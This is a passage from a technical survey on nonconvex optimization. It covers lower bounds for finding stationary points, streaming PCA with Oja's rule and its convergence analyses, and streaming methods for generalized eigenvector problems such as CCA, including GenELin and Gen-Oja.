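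*Sharp First-Order Lower Bounds for Higher-Order Smooth Nonconvex Optimization* (2026) notes that the remaining difference between the exponents was 1/28. For ε = 0.0001, the upper bound is 10 million gradients and the lower bound 7.2 million, again before constants. Work from earlier in 2026 raised the lower bound for deterministic algorithms to ε^(−7/4), and Zhou, Sugiyama and Suzuki (2026), in *Finding Stationary Points under Higher-Order Smoothness*, prove the same bound for randomized ones in sufficiently high dimensions. *Matching Lower Bounds for Randomized First-Order Methods in Hessian-Lipschitz Nonconvex Optimization* (2026) also obtains a matching bound. Its hard functions consist of many successive stages, and an algorithm must gather new information at each one before it can reach a point with a small gradient.

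These results hold only in high dimensions. In two dimensions, assuming only that the gradient changes at a limited rate, Zhou and colleagues give a randomised algorithm that needs about ε^(−4/3) gradient evaluations. Deterministic algorithms that use only gradients need on the order of ε⁻² in the same setting.

The new lower bounds are on the number of gradients needed to find any point with a small gradient, even a saddle, so they also hold for methods that must avoid strict saddles. Accelerated gradient descent with perturbations does avoid them, and it matches the bounds up to logarithmic factors. In high dimensions, avoiding strict saddles therefore slows the best gradient methods by at most logarithmic factors too.

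## Learning an eigenvector from a stream of data

So far we have assumed that the matrix or the full data set is available from the start. In many applications, data points arrive one after another and there are too many to store. The goal is to find the leading eigenvector v₁ of the population covariance matrix Σ. We assume that the data have mean zero, so Σ is the average of xxᵀ over the data distribution. With d measurements per data point, a covariance matrix has d² entries, or 100 million when d = 10,000. A streaming method keeps only a few vectors of length d and uses each data point once.

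### Oja's rule

Erkki Oja proposed the standard method in 1982 as a simplified model of a neuron. It starts from a random unit vector w and repeats two steps for each new data point x:

1. Replace w by w + ηx(xᵀw).
2. Rescale w to length one.

In the model, x contains the neuron's inputs, w contains the strengths of its connections, and xᵀw is its output. A connection gets stronger when its input and the output have the same sign.

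The rule is also stochastic gradient ascent, which follows a gradient estimated from a single sample. On the unit sphere, the Rayleigh quotient of Σ is wᵀΣw, and half its gradient is Σw. The average of x(xᵀw) over the data distribution is also Σw, so each sample gives an unbiased estimate of half the gradient. The rule uses the full gradient rather than the gradient along the sphere, but *The Phase Transition in Online PCA* (Dey, 2026) proves that both versions behave identically in the high-dimensional limit described below.

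Suppose the data points are (2, 1), (2, −1) and their negatives, all equally likely. Then Σ = diag(4, 1) and v₁ = (1, 0). A point and its negative give the same update, so only two updates are possible from any w. With η = 0.1 and before rescaling, they are:

| Current w | After (2, 1) | After (2, −1) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8) | (1, 1) | (0.68, 0.76) | (0.84, 0.88) |
| (0, 1) | (0.2, 1.1) | (−0.2, 1.1) | (0, 1.1) |
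| (1, 0) | (1.4, 0.2) | (1.4, −0.2) | (1.4, 0) |

The starting point (0.6, 0.8) is 53 degrees from v₁, and the two samples reduce this angle to 45 and 48 degrees respectively. The other two rows start at stationary points, where the average update does not change the direction of w. A single sample still turns w by about 10 degrees at the spurious stationary point (0, 1), which helps w escape, and by about 8 degrees at the solution (1, 0), which moves w away from the solution.

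### The phases of a run

Li, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Diffusion Approximations for Online Principal Component Estimation and Global Convergence*, divide a run into three phases. They assume bounded data and approximate the run with differential equations. The approximation becomes exact as the step size η goes to zero, so their step counts are heuristic for any fixed η.

The first phase is the escape from a spurious stationary point. If the method starts exactly at vₖ, its component along v₁ after n steps is roughly

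√η · √(λ₁λₖ / (2(λ₁ − λₖ))) · g · exp(η(λ₁ − λₖ)n),

where g is a standard normal random number. The exponential growth is the same as for gradient descent without noise. The noise supplies an initial component of order √η to grow from, so the escape takes about log(1/η) / (2η(λ₁ − λₖ)) steps. Without noise the method would stay at vₖ for ever.

Once the component along v₁ is large, the random errors largely average out and w turns towards v₁ along an S-shaped curve. This second phase takes on the order of 1/(η(λ₁ − λ₂)) steps, which for small η is short compared with the escape. In the third phase, w fluctuates around v₁. If θ is the angle between them, the average of sin²θ settles near

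η · Σₖ λ₁λₖ / (2(λ₁ − λₖ)),

with the sum running over k = 2, …, d. For eigenvalues 3, 2 and 1 and η = 0.001, this is 0.00375, or an angle of about 3.5 degrees. Starting from v₂, the escape takes about 3,500 steps, and settling down at the end takes about as long.

The noise helps w escape only if it has a component along v₁. In the formula, the initial component vanishes when λₖ = 0, because the data then have no variance along vₖ, so xᵀw is zero for every sample and w never moves. Perturbed gradient descent avoids this problem because its artificial noise has a component in every direction.

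In high dimensions the noise also has a cost. Dey considers Gaussian data with Σ = I + s·v₁v₁ᵀ, so that s is the eigengap, and a constant step size η = c/d. The overlap of w with v₁ starts at about 1/√d, and while it is small, each sample multiplies it on average by about

1 + c(s − c/2)/d.

The term cs/d is the growth the exact gradient would produce. The loss of c²/(2d) comes from rescaling, because each sample adds a vector of typical length c/√d to w, nearly all of it at right angles to both w and v₁, and shrinking w back to length one also shrinks the overlap. If c is larger than 2s, the overlap stays near zero no matter how many samples arrive.

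For smaller c, the search takes about d log d / (c(2s − c)) samples. The overlap then rises within a further order of d samples to a plateau whose square is (s − c/2) / (s(1 + c/2)). Dey's values for s = 1 and d = 10,000 show the conflict between speed and accuracy:

| Step parameter c | Samples until the rise | Final overlap | Final angle to v₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 484,755 | 0.95 | 18° |
| 0.2 | 255,843 | 0.90 | 25° |
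| 0.6 | 109,647 | 0.73 | 43° |
| 1 | 92,103 | 0.58 | 55° |

The leading eigenvector of the sample covariance matrix starts to align with v₁ after about d/s² samples, which is 10,000 here. Oja's rule needs at least log d times as many, even with the fastest step size, c = s. As with the power method, the logarithm comes from the initial overlap of 1/√d. *Online Learning for Sparse PCA in High Dimensions* (2016) gives an exact formula for the overlap that applies to starts that already have a fixed overlap. Dey notes that on the order of d samples are enough from such starts.

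### Products of random matrices

For a strongly convex loss, the usual analysis of stochastic gradient methods shows that the expected squared distance to the minimum shrinks at every step until it reaches a noise floor. But near the spurious stationary points of the eigenvector problem, the updates are still noisy while the expected progress is almost zero. A single sample can undo all progress. In the example above, if w points along (1, 7), the sample (2, −1) moves it to exactly (0, 1). Jain, Jin and colleagues (2016), in *Streaming PCA*, point out that after such a step the method would fail even if every later update used Σ itself.

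They avoid the problem by studying all the updates together. Rescaling changes only the length of w, so it can wait until the end. With Aₜ = xₜxₜᵀ for the t-th sample, the result after n samples is the vector Bₙw₀, rescaled to length one, where w₀ is the random start and

Bₙ = (I + ηₙAₙ) ⋯ (I + η₁A₁).

Oja's rule is therefore a single step of the power method with the random matrix Bₙ. From a random start, the error is small with high probability if Bₙ stretches vectors much more along v₁ than in all other directions combined.

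The samples are independent, so we can average over one factor of the product at a time. At each step, the expected squared size of Bₙ along v₁ grows by a factor of at least 1 + 2ηλ₁. In the other directions it grows by at most about 1 + 2ηλ₂, plus a leak of order η²V from the v₁ direction. Here V is the largest eigenvalue of the average of (xxᵀ − Σ)², a measure of the noise. Jain and colleagues also bound the variance of the size along v₁, to ensure that it is rarely far below its average. With δ = λ₁ − λ₂ for the eigengap and a constant step size, their bound on sin²θ is, up to a constant factor,

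d · exp(−2ηδn) + ηV/(2δ),

as long as η²n(V + λ₁²) is small. The exponential term is what remains of the random start, and the other term is the noise floor. A larger η reduces the former and raises the latter.

### How many samples are enough

A decreasing step size removes the noise floor. Jain and colleagues use ηₜ = α/(δ(β + t)), where α is larger than ½ and β is large enough to keep the early steps small. For n > β, with probability at least 1 − p,

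sin²θ ≤ (C log(1/p)/p²) · [ d(β/n)^(2α) + α²V / ((2α − 1)δ²n) ],

where C is a constant. If α is above ½, the term from the random start falls faster than 1/n, so for large n the error is of order V/(δ²n).

Halving the eigengap therefore quadruples the number of samples needed, but only doubles the bound for gradient descent with exact gradients. With a smaller gap, the method corrects old errors more slowly, so more of them accumulate. It also needs larger steps to make the same progress, and larger steps add more noise.

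For the leading eigenvector of the sample covariance matrix, the standard bound is 16V log(d/p)/(δ²n) plus a term of order 1/n². It depends on V, δ and n in the same way as the bound for Oja's rule, but has an additional factor of log d. Both results are upper bounds, so this factor doesn't show that Oja's rule is more accurate, and Jain and colleagues cite work that removes the logarithm for the sample covariance matrix when n is large. *Beyond Sin-Squared Error* (Kumar, Pandey and Sarkar, 2025) summarises the results as showing that the two methods have the same error.

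The bound for Oja's rule still depends on the dimension d. For Gaussian data, V is about λ₁ times the sum of all eigenvalues, which in Dey's model is proportional to d. The start-up term also contains d explicitly, and the bound is uninformative until n exceeds β, which grows with V. The extra factor of log d in Dey's result comes from this start-up phase.

The bound also scales poorly with the failure probability p. A simple remedy is to run several copies of the algorithm on separate parts of the stream and select a result that is close to most of the others. The number of copies only needs to grow like log(1/p).

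### The step size needs the eigengap

The classical conditions for convergence are that the step sizes add up to infinity, so that the effect of the starting point vanishes, and that their squares have a finite sum, so that the noise dies out. Both conditions hold for ηₜ = C/t with any positive C, but the speed of convergence depends heavily on C. The error left from the random start shrinks like n^(−2Cδ), so the total error falls like 1/n only if C is larger than 1/(2δ).

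Suppose δ = 0.1. With C = 10, the error falls like 1/n. With C = 1, it falls like n^(−0.2), so reducing it tenfold takes 100,000 times as many samples. A user who doesn't know v₁ seldom knows δ either, and so usually has to guess C. Guessing too high is less harmful than guessing too low. With C = 100, the noise term in the bound of Jain and colleagues is about five times as large as with C = 10, and the start-up phase is longer.

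The same difficulty arises in finding the top k eigenvectors. The method updates k vectors at once and makes them perpendicular again after each sample. Huang, Niles-Weed and Ward (2021), in *Streaming k-PCA*, proved nearly optimal guarantees for this version, allowing updates Aₜ of any rank rather than only xxᵀ. Their schedule, which *Optimal Rates for Adaptive Private k-PCA* (2026) restates, uses constant steps during the initial search and then steps that shrink like 1/t. The eigengap determines the step sizes in both stages. In practice, people often choose a schedule of the form c·t^(−a) by trial and error, and *High-dimensional Adaptive MCMC with Reduced Computational Complexity* (2026) cites a recommended range of 0.5 < a ≤ 1.

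### Averaging

Pham, Rinaldo and Sarkar (2026), in *Streaming PCA*, choose the step sizes without knowing the eigengap. They run several copies of the algorithm with small constant steps on the first half of the data to find a rough solution. They then continue on the second half with ηₜ = t^(−a), where a is between ½ and 1, and return the average of the estimates from that half instead of the last estimate.

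These steps are larger than C/t, so the effect of the starting point fades quickly, but each estimate is too noisy. Averaging the estimates reduces the noise, as a rough calculation shows. With step size η, the squared error of one estimate is about ηV/(2δ), and errors persist for about 1/(ηδ) steps, so n steps contain on the order of ηδn nearly independent errors. Averaging divides the squared error by this number, so η cancels and the result is V/(δ²n), up to a constant.

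Pham and colleagues prove that the leading part of the error matches that of the maximum likelihood estimator, up to a constant factor and a factor logarithmic in the failure probability. They assume the data are independent and bounded, but state that the convergence theorem behind their analysis extends to sub-Gaussian data, whose tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution.

The eigengap δ still determines when the guarantee begins to apply, because one of the conditions requires n to be at least of order (1/δ)^(1/(1−a)), ignoring logarithms. With a = 2/3, the value used in the simulations, halving the gap raises this requirement eightfold. A user who doesn't know the gap can still run the method, but can't tell from the theorem whether the stream has been long enough.

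The schedule also depends on the units of measurement. Xu and Li (2026), in *Inference and Uncertainty Quantification for Streaming r-PCA* (not the Xu and Li of the shift-and-invert method), note that multiplying the data by c and dividing η by c² leaves the run unchanged. Switching from metres to millimetres therefore has the same effect as making every step a million times larger. The theorem of Pham and colleagues accounts for this by requiring more samples when the data values are large. The problem does not arise in their simulations because they first replace pairs of data points with unit vectors along their differences. The error then fell like 1/n from 1,600 samples onwards, but it was a constant factor above that of methods that store a full matrix. In 4,000 dimensions, the streaming method used 0.34 megabytes of memory and the others used more than 280.

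### Guarantees without an eigengap

If λ₁ and λ₂ are almost equal, one can instead ask for a vector with little weight on clearly inferior directions. Gu, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Gap-Free Streaming PCA Beyond Rank-One Updates*, allow a squared weight of at most ε on the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are below (1 − γ)λ₁, where the user chooses γ. They prove that Oja's rule needs about

V/(λ₁²γ²ε) + 1/γ

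samples, up to logarithmic factors, and that no method can improve the first term by more than such factors. For λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 0.999, setting γ = 0.1 reduces the leading term by a factor of 10,000 compared with separating v₁ from v₂.

Their proof compares the random product Bₙ with its average, (I + ηₙΣ) ⋯ (I + η₁Σ). Multiplying by this average is the ordinary power method, which suppresses inferior directions whether or not the top two eigenvalues differ. The relative distance between Bₙ and its average is small when V times the sum of the squared step sizes is small. The proof needs only a bound on V, whereas Jain and colleagues also assumed that no single sample deviates from Σ by more than a fixed amount. However, the number of samples needed grows polynomially in the inverse of the permitted failure probability. A modified algorithm that combines several runs reduces this growth to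 a power of a logarithm.

Gu and colleagues also answer a question that Jain and colleagues had left open about the Rayleigh quotient, rather than the angle. Reaching wᵀΣw ≥ (1 − κ)λ₁ takes about V/(λ₁²κ²) + 1/κ samples, again up to logarithms and without requiring an eigengap. The step sizes in the main theorem depend on λ₁, γ and V, so the method still needs tuning.

### Error bars for several eigenvectors

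Xu and Li study how the error is distributed, which one needs to know to construct a confidence region. They also show that the noise measure V overstates the difficulty. If all the data lie on one line through the origin, at random distances from it, V is positive because the lengths vary, but a single non-zero sample determines v₁ exactly. Only noise that mixes the leading directions with the others causes an error.

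For one eigenvector and sub-Gaussian data, their bound on sin²θ is, up to logarithmic factors, λ₁(λ₂ + … + λ_d)/(δ²n), which gets smaller as the variance outside v₁ decreases. They prove a corresponding bound for the top r eigenvectors and a lower bound that nearly matches it. If there is no variance outside the top r directions, the error instead decays exponentially.

They then show that the error is approximately Gaussian and estimate its distribution with an online bootstrap, which runs extra copies of the method with random weights on the samples. Kumar and colleagues had already given confidence intervals for single entries of the leading eigenvector, using subsamples of the stream instead of weighted copies. Both analyses use step sizes proportional to log n/(δn), so they require knowing the eigengap δ, which averaging was designed to make unnecessary.

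### Stochastic gradient descent on other losses

Near a minimum where a smooth loss has positive curvature in every direction, a gradient step acts almost linearly on the error. The noise floor proportional to η and the benefit of averaging should therefore carry over from streaming PCA. The general theory of averaging is older than its application to streaming PCA. Averaging requires the estimates to be close to the same minimum, since v₁ and −v₁ are both solutions but their average is zero. This is one reason to find a rough solution before averaging. A gradient step is also almost linear near a strict saddle, where noise along a direction of negative curvature starts the escape, as it does for Oja's rule.

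The global guarantees are harder to transfer to neural networks. In Oja's rule, the matrix I + ηxxᵀ does not depend on w, so each new factor of Bₙ is independent of the earlier ones, and the average of the product is the product of the averages. In a neural network, the gradient is generally not linear in the weights. If an update is written as a matrix acting on the weights, that matrix depends on the current weights, and therefore on every earlier sample, so the factors can no longer be averaged one at a time. The section on linear neural networks returns to gradient noise in such a case, and the next section covers Oja-type rules for pairs of matrices.

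The theorems above also assume that every sample is new and independent, whereas neural networks often train on the same data several times. Independence is not always essential. *High-dimensional Adaptive MCMC with Reduced Computational Complexity* applies Oja's rule to successive states of a Markov chain, and separate guarantees exist for that setting. Reusing a sample is different, because w already depends on the sample when it is used again.

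## The generalized eigenvector problem

The ordinary eigenvector problem measures the length of a vector x by xᵀx. Several classical problems in statistics need xᵀBx instead, where B is a positive definite matrix. The task is then to maximise the generalized Rayleigh quotient

xᵀAx / xᵀBx

for a symmetric matrix A. The gradient of the quotient is zero exactly when Ax = λBx, where λ is the value of the quotient at x, so the stationary directions are the generalized eigenvectors of the pair (A, B). In this section, λ₁ ≥ … ≥ λ_d and the eigengap refer to the generalized eigenvalues.

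Take A = diag(2, 1) and B = diag(4, 1). The generalized eigenvectors are e₁, with eigenvalue 2/4 = 0.5, and e₂, with eigenvalue 1/1 = 1. The solution is therefore e₂, although e₁ is the leading eigenvector of A. The numerator is twice as large along e₁, but the denominator is four times as large.

### Class separation and correlation

Fisher discriminant analysis finds the direction that best separates labelled groups of data. A is the covariance matrix of the group means, and B is the average covariance matrix within the groups. In the example, the group means lie further apart along e₁ than along e₂, but the groups are so spread out along e₁ that they overlap more in that direction. With only two groups, A is proportional to mmᵀ, where m is the difference between their means, and the best direction is B⁻¹m.

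Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which the statistician Harold Hotelling introduced in 1936, compares two sets of measurements on the same objects, such as the gene activity and the medical images of the same patients. Let x and y be the two sets, with mean zero, covariance matrices Sₓ and S_y, and cross-covariance matrix Sₓᵧ, the average of xyᵀ. CCA looks for weights φ and ψ that make the correlation between φᵀx and ψᵀy as large as possible. Since rescaling φ or ψ does not change the correlation, we can maximise φᵀSₓᵧψ subject to φᵀSₓφ = 1 and ψᵀS_yψ = 1. The stationary points satisfy

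Sₓᵧψ = λSₓφ and Sₓᵧᵀφ = λS_yψ,

where λ is the correlation. Stacking φ and ψ into one vector turns these equations into a generalized eigenvector problem. A contains Sₓᵧ and its transpose in the off-diagonal blocks and zeros elsewhere, while B contains Sₓ and S_y in the diagonal blocks.

Suppose that each set has just one measurement, with variances 4 and 1 and covariance 1. The correlation is 1/√(4 × 1) = 0.5. The matrix A has rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), and B = diag(4, 1). The vector (1, 2) has generalized eigenvalue 0.5, as expected, and (−1, 2) has −0.5. The eigenvalues of a CCA problem always come in such pairs, because changing the sign of φ changes the sign of the correlation. (Deep CCA replaces the linear weights with neural networks; the next section covers unconstrained losses for it.)

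### A change of variables

Let B^(1/2) be the positive definite matrix whose square is B, and let w = B^(1/2)x. The generalized Rayleigh quotient becomes

wᵀMw / wᵀw, with M = B^(−1/2)AB^(−1/2),

which is an ordinary Rayleigh quotient. The eigenvalues of M are the generalized eigenvalues of (A, B), and each eigenvector u of M gives a generalized eigenvector v = B^(−1/2)u. In the example, M = diag(0.5, 1).

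This substitution is an invertible linear map, so it takes stationary points to stationary points and preserves the number of directions with positive, negative and zero curvature at each. Every spurious stationary point is therefore still a strict saddle, and there are still no spurious local minima. The map does not preserve angles or the size of the curvature, which affects the speed of gradient methods. The eigenvectors of M are perpendicular, whereas the generalized eigenvectors satisfy vᵢᵀBvⱼ = 0. *The Symmetric Generalized Eigenvalue Problem as a Nash Equilibrium* (Gemp, Chen and McWilliams, 2022) gives a two-dimensional example in which the generalized eigenvectors are 71 degrees apart.

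The substitution is often impractical as an algorithm. *Efficient Algorithms for Large-scale Generalized Eigenvector Computation and Canonical Correlation Analysis* (Ge, Jin and colleagues, 2016) applies CCA to web address data with two sets of 100,000 features each. The covariance matrix of one set has 10 billion entries, and computing B^(−1/2) takes on the order of d³ operations. B may also have a convenient structure, such as mostly zero entries, that B^(−1/2) lacks.

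With streaming data, B^(−1/2) is not available. Each data point y gives only yyᵀ as an estimate of B, and this matrix has rank one, so it has no inverse in more than one dimension. Even if these estimates had inverses, the average of the inverses would generally not be the inverse of the average. Working with B⁻¹A avoids the square root but still requires an inverse, and B⁻¹A is usually not symmetric.

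### The Lagrangian and its equilibria

Another approach keeps A and B as they are and adds a variable for the constraint xᵀBx = 1. The Lagrangian of the problem is

L(x, y) = −xᵀAx + y(xᵀBx − 1),

where the number y is the multiplier. One minimises L over x and maximises it over y. An equilibrium is a point where both gradients are zero. The gradient in y is zero when x satisfies the constraint, and the gradient in x is zero when Ax = yBx. The equilibria are therefore the generalized eigenvectors with xᵀBx = 1, and the multiplier at each is its eigenvalue.

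Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *On Landscape of Lagrangian Function and Stochastic Search for Constrained Nonconvex Optimization*, classify these equilibria. (They published a later version in 2019 as *On Constrained Nonconvex Stochastic Optimization*.) Every equilibrium is a saddle point of L in x and y together, so the usual distinction between minima and saddles is of no use here. Chen and colleagues look only at the Hessian in x, which is 2(λB − A). They call an equilibrium unstable if this Hessian has a negative eigenvalue. A stable equilibrium has no such eigenvalue, and L is strongly convex around it once one restricts x to suitable directions. The example has one pair of each kind:

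| Equilibrium | Multiplier | Hessian in x | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| (½, 0) and (−½, 0) | 0.5 | diag(0, −1) | Unstable |
| (0, 1) and (0, −1) | 1 | diag(4, 0) | Stable |

The zeros occur along x, because (λB − A)x = 0 at every equilibrium. A move in that direction changes only the length of x, which the constraint fixes.

The other two entries show how B distorts the curvature. If we scale every generalized eigenvector so that vᵀBv = 1, the curvature at vᵢ in the direction of vⱼ is

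2(λᵢ − λⱼ) / ‖vⱼ‖².

The difference between the eigenvalues is 0.5 in both rows. But the eigenvector along e₁ has length ½, so the curvature towards it is four times as large as the curvature towards e₂. When B = I, all the eigenvectors have length one, and the curvatures at the two equilibria differ only in sign.

To find r generalized eigenvectors at once, we replace x with a matrix X with r columns and require XᵀBX = I. The multiplier becomes an r × r matrix. As with the factorisation XXᵀ, rotating the columns of X leaves the objective unchanged, so we can group equilibria that differ only by such a rotation into one class. If the eigenvalues are distinct, each class corresponds to a choice of r generalized eigenvectors out of d. For d = 10 and r = 3, there are 120 classes.

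Only the class with the three largest eigenvalues is stable. Any other choice leaves out some vⱼ with a larger eigenvalue than a chosen vᵢ, and tilting the column vᵢ towards vⱼ lowers the loss at second order. Each of the 119 wrong subspaces therefore has a direction of negative curvature. When eigenvalues coincide, the choice of eigenvectors is no longer unique and the equilibria can form continuous families.

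For several vectors, the definition of stability should consider only directions along the constraint set. Chen and colleagues state that the full Hessian in X has no negative eigenvalue at the best class. But at the solution (v₁, v₂), adding a small multiple of v₁ to the second column gives a curvature proportional to λ₂ − λ₁, which is negative if the eigenvalues differ. This change breaks the constraint v₁ᵀBv₂ = 0. With the corrected definition, the best class has no negative curvature, and the count of one good class in 120 is correct.

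### A large eigengap is no longer enough

The number of steps depends mainly on the eigengap when B = I, but for a general B it also depends on the condition number κ(B), the ratio of the largest eigenvalue of B to the smallest. Ge and colleagues show that this dependence is unavoidable for a broad class of methods. When A = mmᵀ for some vector m, as in discriminant analysis with two groups, the leading generalized eigenvector is a multiple of B⁻¹m, so finding it amounts to solving the linear system Bz = m.

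All the other generalized eigenvalues are zero in this case, so the relative eigengap is as large as possible and the power method on M would finish in one step. The difficulty comes entirely from B. A method that starts from m and only multiplies by B and combines the results needs on the order of √κ(B) multiplications to halve the error, unless it can exploit special structure.

The condition number also appears in the analysis of gradient ascent on the set xᵀBx = 1. Bresch, Melnyk and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Zeroth-Order Method for Computing Generalized Rayleigh Quotients*, prove that the smallest squared gradient among the points x₀, …, xₙ is at most

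4‖A‖(1 + κ(B)) / (n + 1)

times the initial distance of the quotient from λ₁, where ‖A‖ is the largest absolute eigenvalue of A. For large κ(B), the bound grows in proportion to it.

### Inexact power steps

When both matrices are available, the power method for B⁻¹A does not need B⁻¹ explicitly. GenELin, the algorithm of Ge and colleagues, starts from a random vector x and repeats two steps:

1. Approximately minimise ½zᵀBz − zᵀAx over all vectors z. The exact minimiser is B⁻¹Ax.
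2. Rescale z so that zᵀBz = 1, and use it as the next x.

The problem in the first step is convex, and accelerated gradient descent reduces its error by a constant factor in about √κ(B) multiplications by B. Solving every such problem to the final accuracy ε would take about log(1/ε) times as long, and the method already needs about log(1/ε) power steps. Ge and colleagues avoid the extra factor of log(1/ε) by starting each solve from ρx, where ρ is the current value of the quotient. Near the solution, B⁻¹Ax is almost λ₁x, so this starting point becomes more accurate as x does. Each solve then only has to reduce the error by a factor that does not depend on ε.

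The method converges more slowly than with exact solves, but not by much. Let θ be the angle between x and v₁, computed with xᵀBv₁ in place of the usual inner product. If the errors are small enough, each step multiplies tan θ by at most

(|λ₁| + 3|λ₂|) / (3|λ₁| + |λ₂|),

where λ₁ and λ₂ are now the two eigenvalues with the largest absolute values. For |λ₂| = |λ₁|/2, this factor is 0.71, compared with 0.5 for exact steps. With g = 1 − |λ₂|/|λ₁|, the total number of multiplications by B is about

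(√κ(B) / g) · log(1/ε),

up to further logarithmic factors.

In CCA, the eigenvalues come in pairs ±λ, so the gap g would be zero. Ge and colleagues therefore compute 2k vectors to find k pairs of weights. For k = 1, the two vectors span a plane that contains (φ, ψ) and (−φ, ψ). The first half of a random vector in this plane is a multiple of φ and the second half is a multiple of ψ, so rescaling the two halves separately gives the solution.

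Ge and colleagues tested the method on 60,000 images of handwritten digits, with the left and right halves of each image as the two sets of measurements. The angle for the combined vectors fell steadily, as the theory predicts, but the angles for the separate halves were sometimes close to 90 degrees during the run. On the web addresses, the method needed fewer operations than earlier algorithms to capture the same amount of correlation. For the images and for a second data set of neighbouring words, the covariance matrices were so badly conditioned that they first added a multiple of the identity to them. This makes B better conditioned but slightly changes the problem.

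Shift-and-invert improves the dependence on the eigengap here as well. Xu and Li replace the convex problem above with one whose Hessian is σB − A, where σ is slightly larger than λ₁. If no generalized eigenvalue is negative, the eigenvalues of this Hessian lie between (σ − λ₁) times the smallest eigenvalue of B and σ times the largest. Its condition number is therefore at most κ(B) · σ/(σ − λ₁). Accelerated gradient descent takes the square root of the whole product, so the total number of inner steps is of the order of

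√(κ(B) · λ₁/Δₚ) · log(1/ε),

where Δₚ is the distance from λ₁ to the next distinct eigenvalue. With B = I, this is the rate from the section on the unit sphere.

The bound for GenELin takes the square root of κ(B) but not of the relative gap. For κ(B) = 100 and a relative gap of 1%, the resulting factor is 1,000 in GenELin's bound and 100 in Xu and Li's. Xu and Li's contribution was to reach this rate with gradient steps on the constraint set. Allen-Zhu and Li's LazyCCA, a 2017 method based on power steps, already depended on the square root of the gap.

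### Random planes with a second matrix

The random-plane method from the section on the unit sphere also extends to this problem. From the current vector v, Bresch, Melnyk and colleagues draw a random direction x with xᵀBv = 0 and move to the best vector of the form v + τx. Because of the condition on x, the quotient has a simple form,

(a + bτ + cτ²) / (1 + dτ²),

where a = vᵀAv, b = 2xᵀAv, c = xᵀAx and d = xᵀBx (d is not the dimension here), and v satisfies vᵀBv = 1. The best τ then solves a quadratic equation. Each step needs products with A and B, but neither B⁻¹ nor a transpose.

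Bresch, Melnyk and colleagues proved that the method approaches the set of global maximisers with probability one from a random start. Bresch and Melnyk later extended their analysis of exponential convergence from the ordinary quotient to the generalized one.

Some simulation software computes only Av and Bv for a quotient of the form ‖Av‖²/‖Bv‖². The matrix in the denominator is then BᵀB, so even the condition on the random direction would require a transpose. Bresch (2026), in *Generalization of Zeroth-Order Method for Quotients of Quadratic Functions*, draws the direction from the whole sphere. The best vector in the plane then comes from a 2 × 2 generalized eigenvector problem, whose entries are inner products of Av and Ax and of Bv and Bx. Bresch proves that the quotient still converges to λ₁ with probability one. But these methods need accurate products with both matrices, so they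 do not solve the streaming problem.

### Why one sample gives a biased gradient

In streaming PCA, the product of a single sample xxᵀ with the current vector is an unbiased estimate of half the gradient. This is no longer true for the generalized quotient. Half its gradient at v is

[(vᵀBv)Av − (vᵀAv)Bv] / (vᵀBv)².

The numerator contains products of two averages, and the denominator is the square of another. An average of quotients generally differs from the quotient of the averages.

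The error can reverse the direction of the step. Let A = diag(2, 1) be known exactly, and let each sample of B be either diag(1, 1) or diag(7, 1) with equal probability, so that the average is diag(4, 1) as before. At v = (0.6, 0.8), the estimates are:

| Sample of B | Numerator alone | Full quotient |
|---|---|---|
| diag(1, 1) | (0.38, −0.29) | (0.38, −0.29) |
| diag(7, 1) | (−1.92, 1.44) | (−0.19, 0.14) |
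| Average | (−0.77, 0.58) | (0.10, −0.07) |

The average in the last column points towards e₁, the wrong answer. Gradient ascent with these estimates maximises the average of the sample quotients, which is (2 + 2/7)/2 ≈ 1.14 at e₁ and 1 at e₂. Using single samples therefore changes the solution and creates a spurious local maximum at e₂, so the landscape is no longer benign. Taking more samples per step reduces the bias but does not remove it.

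### Scaled gradients

The middle column of the table suggests a remedy, which is to leave out the denominator. Li and Jordan (2022), in *Nonconvex Stochastic Scaled-Gradient Descent and Generalized Eigenvector Problems*, use the update

v + η[(vᵀB̃v)Ãv − (vᵀÃv)B̃v],

rescaled to unit length, where Ã and B̃ are independent samples of A and B. Independence matters because the average of a product equals the product of the averages only if the two factors are uncorrelated. In CCA, one data point provides samples of both matrices, so the method uses two data points per update.

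The average update is the true gradient multiplied by the positive number (vᵀBv)²/2, so it points in the right direction, but the effective step size changes with v. In the example, this factor is 8 at e₁ and 0.5 at e₂.

This uneven scaling helps there. On the unit circle, the quotient has a curvature of 0.25 at e₁ and −4 at e₂. Ordinary gradient ascent converges to e₂ only if the step size is below 0.5, so near e₁ the component along e₂ grows by at most 12.5 per cent per step. With the scaled gradient, small deviations grow by a factor of 1 + 2η near e₁ and shrink by a factor of 1 − 2η near e₂, so a step size that suits one point also suits the other. For any diagonal matrices, the corresponding rate between eᵢ and eⱼ is bᵢbⱼ(λⱼ − λᵢ), where the bᵢ are the entries of B. The scaling therefore doesn't remove the effect of conditioning in higher dimensions, because two directions with small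 entries in B still take a long time to separate.

Li and Jordan prove that, from a sufficiently good start, the distance to the solution after T updates is of order 1/√T. No method can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors. How close the start must be does not depend on the dimension. They treat arbitrary starts separately, in two phases. Averaging the later estimates gives an approximately normal error, as in streaming PCA.

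### Gen-Oja

Gen-Oja, an algorithm by Bhatia, Pacchiano and colleagues (2018), in *Gen-Oja*, avoids the biased quotient in another way. It keeps two vectors. For each new pair of samples Ã and B̃:

1. Replace w by w − α(B̃w − Ãv).
2. Replace v by v + βw, and rescale v to length one.

The first line is a stochastic gradient step on ½wᵀBw − wᵀAv, the convex problem from GenELin. Its gradient, Bw − Av, contains no products of averages, so single samples give an unbiased estimate. If v were fixed, w would fluctuate around B⁻¹Av, and the second line is then a step of Oja's rule for B⁻¹A. In the running example, B⁻¹A = diag(0.5, 1), so for v = (0.6, 0.8) the vector w fluctuates around (0.3, 0.8). Adding a multiple of w therefore turns v towards e₂. With B = I and α = 1, Gen-Oja is exactly Oja's rule.

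w must change much faster than v to keep up with it, so Bhatia and colleagues let α shrink like 1/log t and β like 1/t. The difference between w and B⁻¹Av depends on all the earlier samples, so the errors in the second line are not independent, unlike those in Oja's rule. But the influence of w's past values decays exponentially. Over about log t samples, v hardly moves, while w becomes almost independent of its starting value. The average error, given the samples before that stretch, is therefore small.

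With this control on the errors, Bhatia and colleagues adapt Jain and colleagues' analysis of random matrix products. For bounded samples and a random start, they prove that, with a fixed probability, the squared sine of the angle to v₁, measured with B, falls like 1/n up to logarithmic factors. This corresponds to the 1/√n rate for the distance itself.

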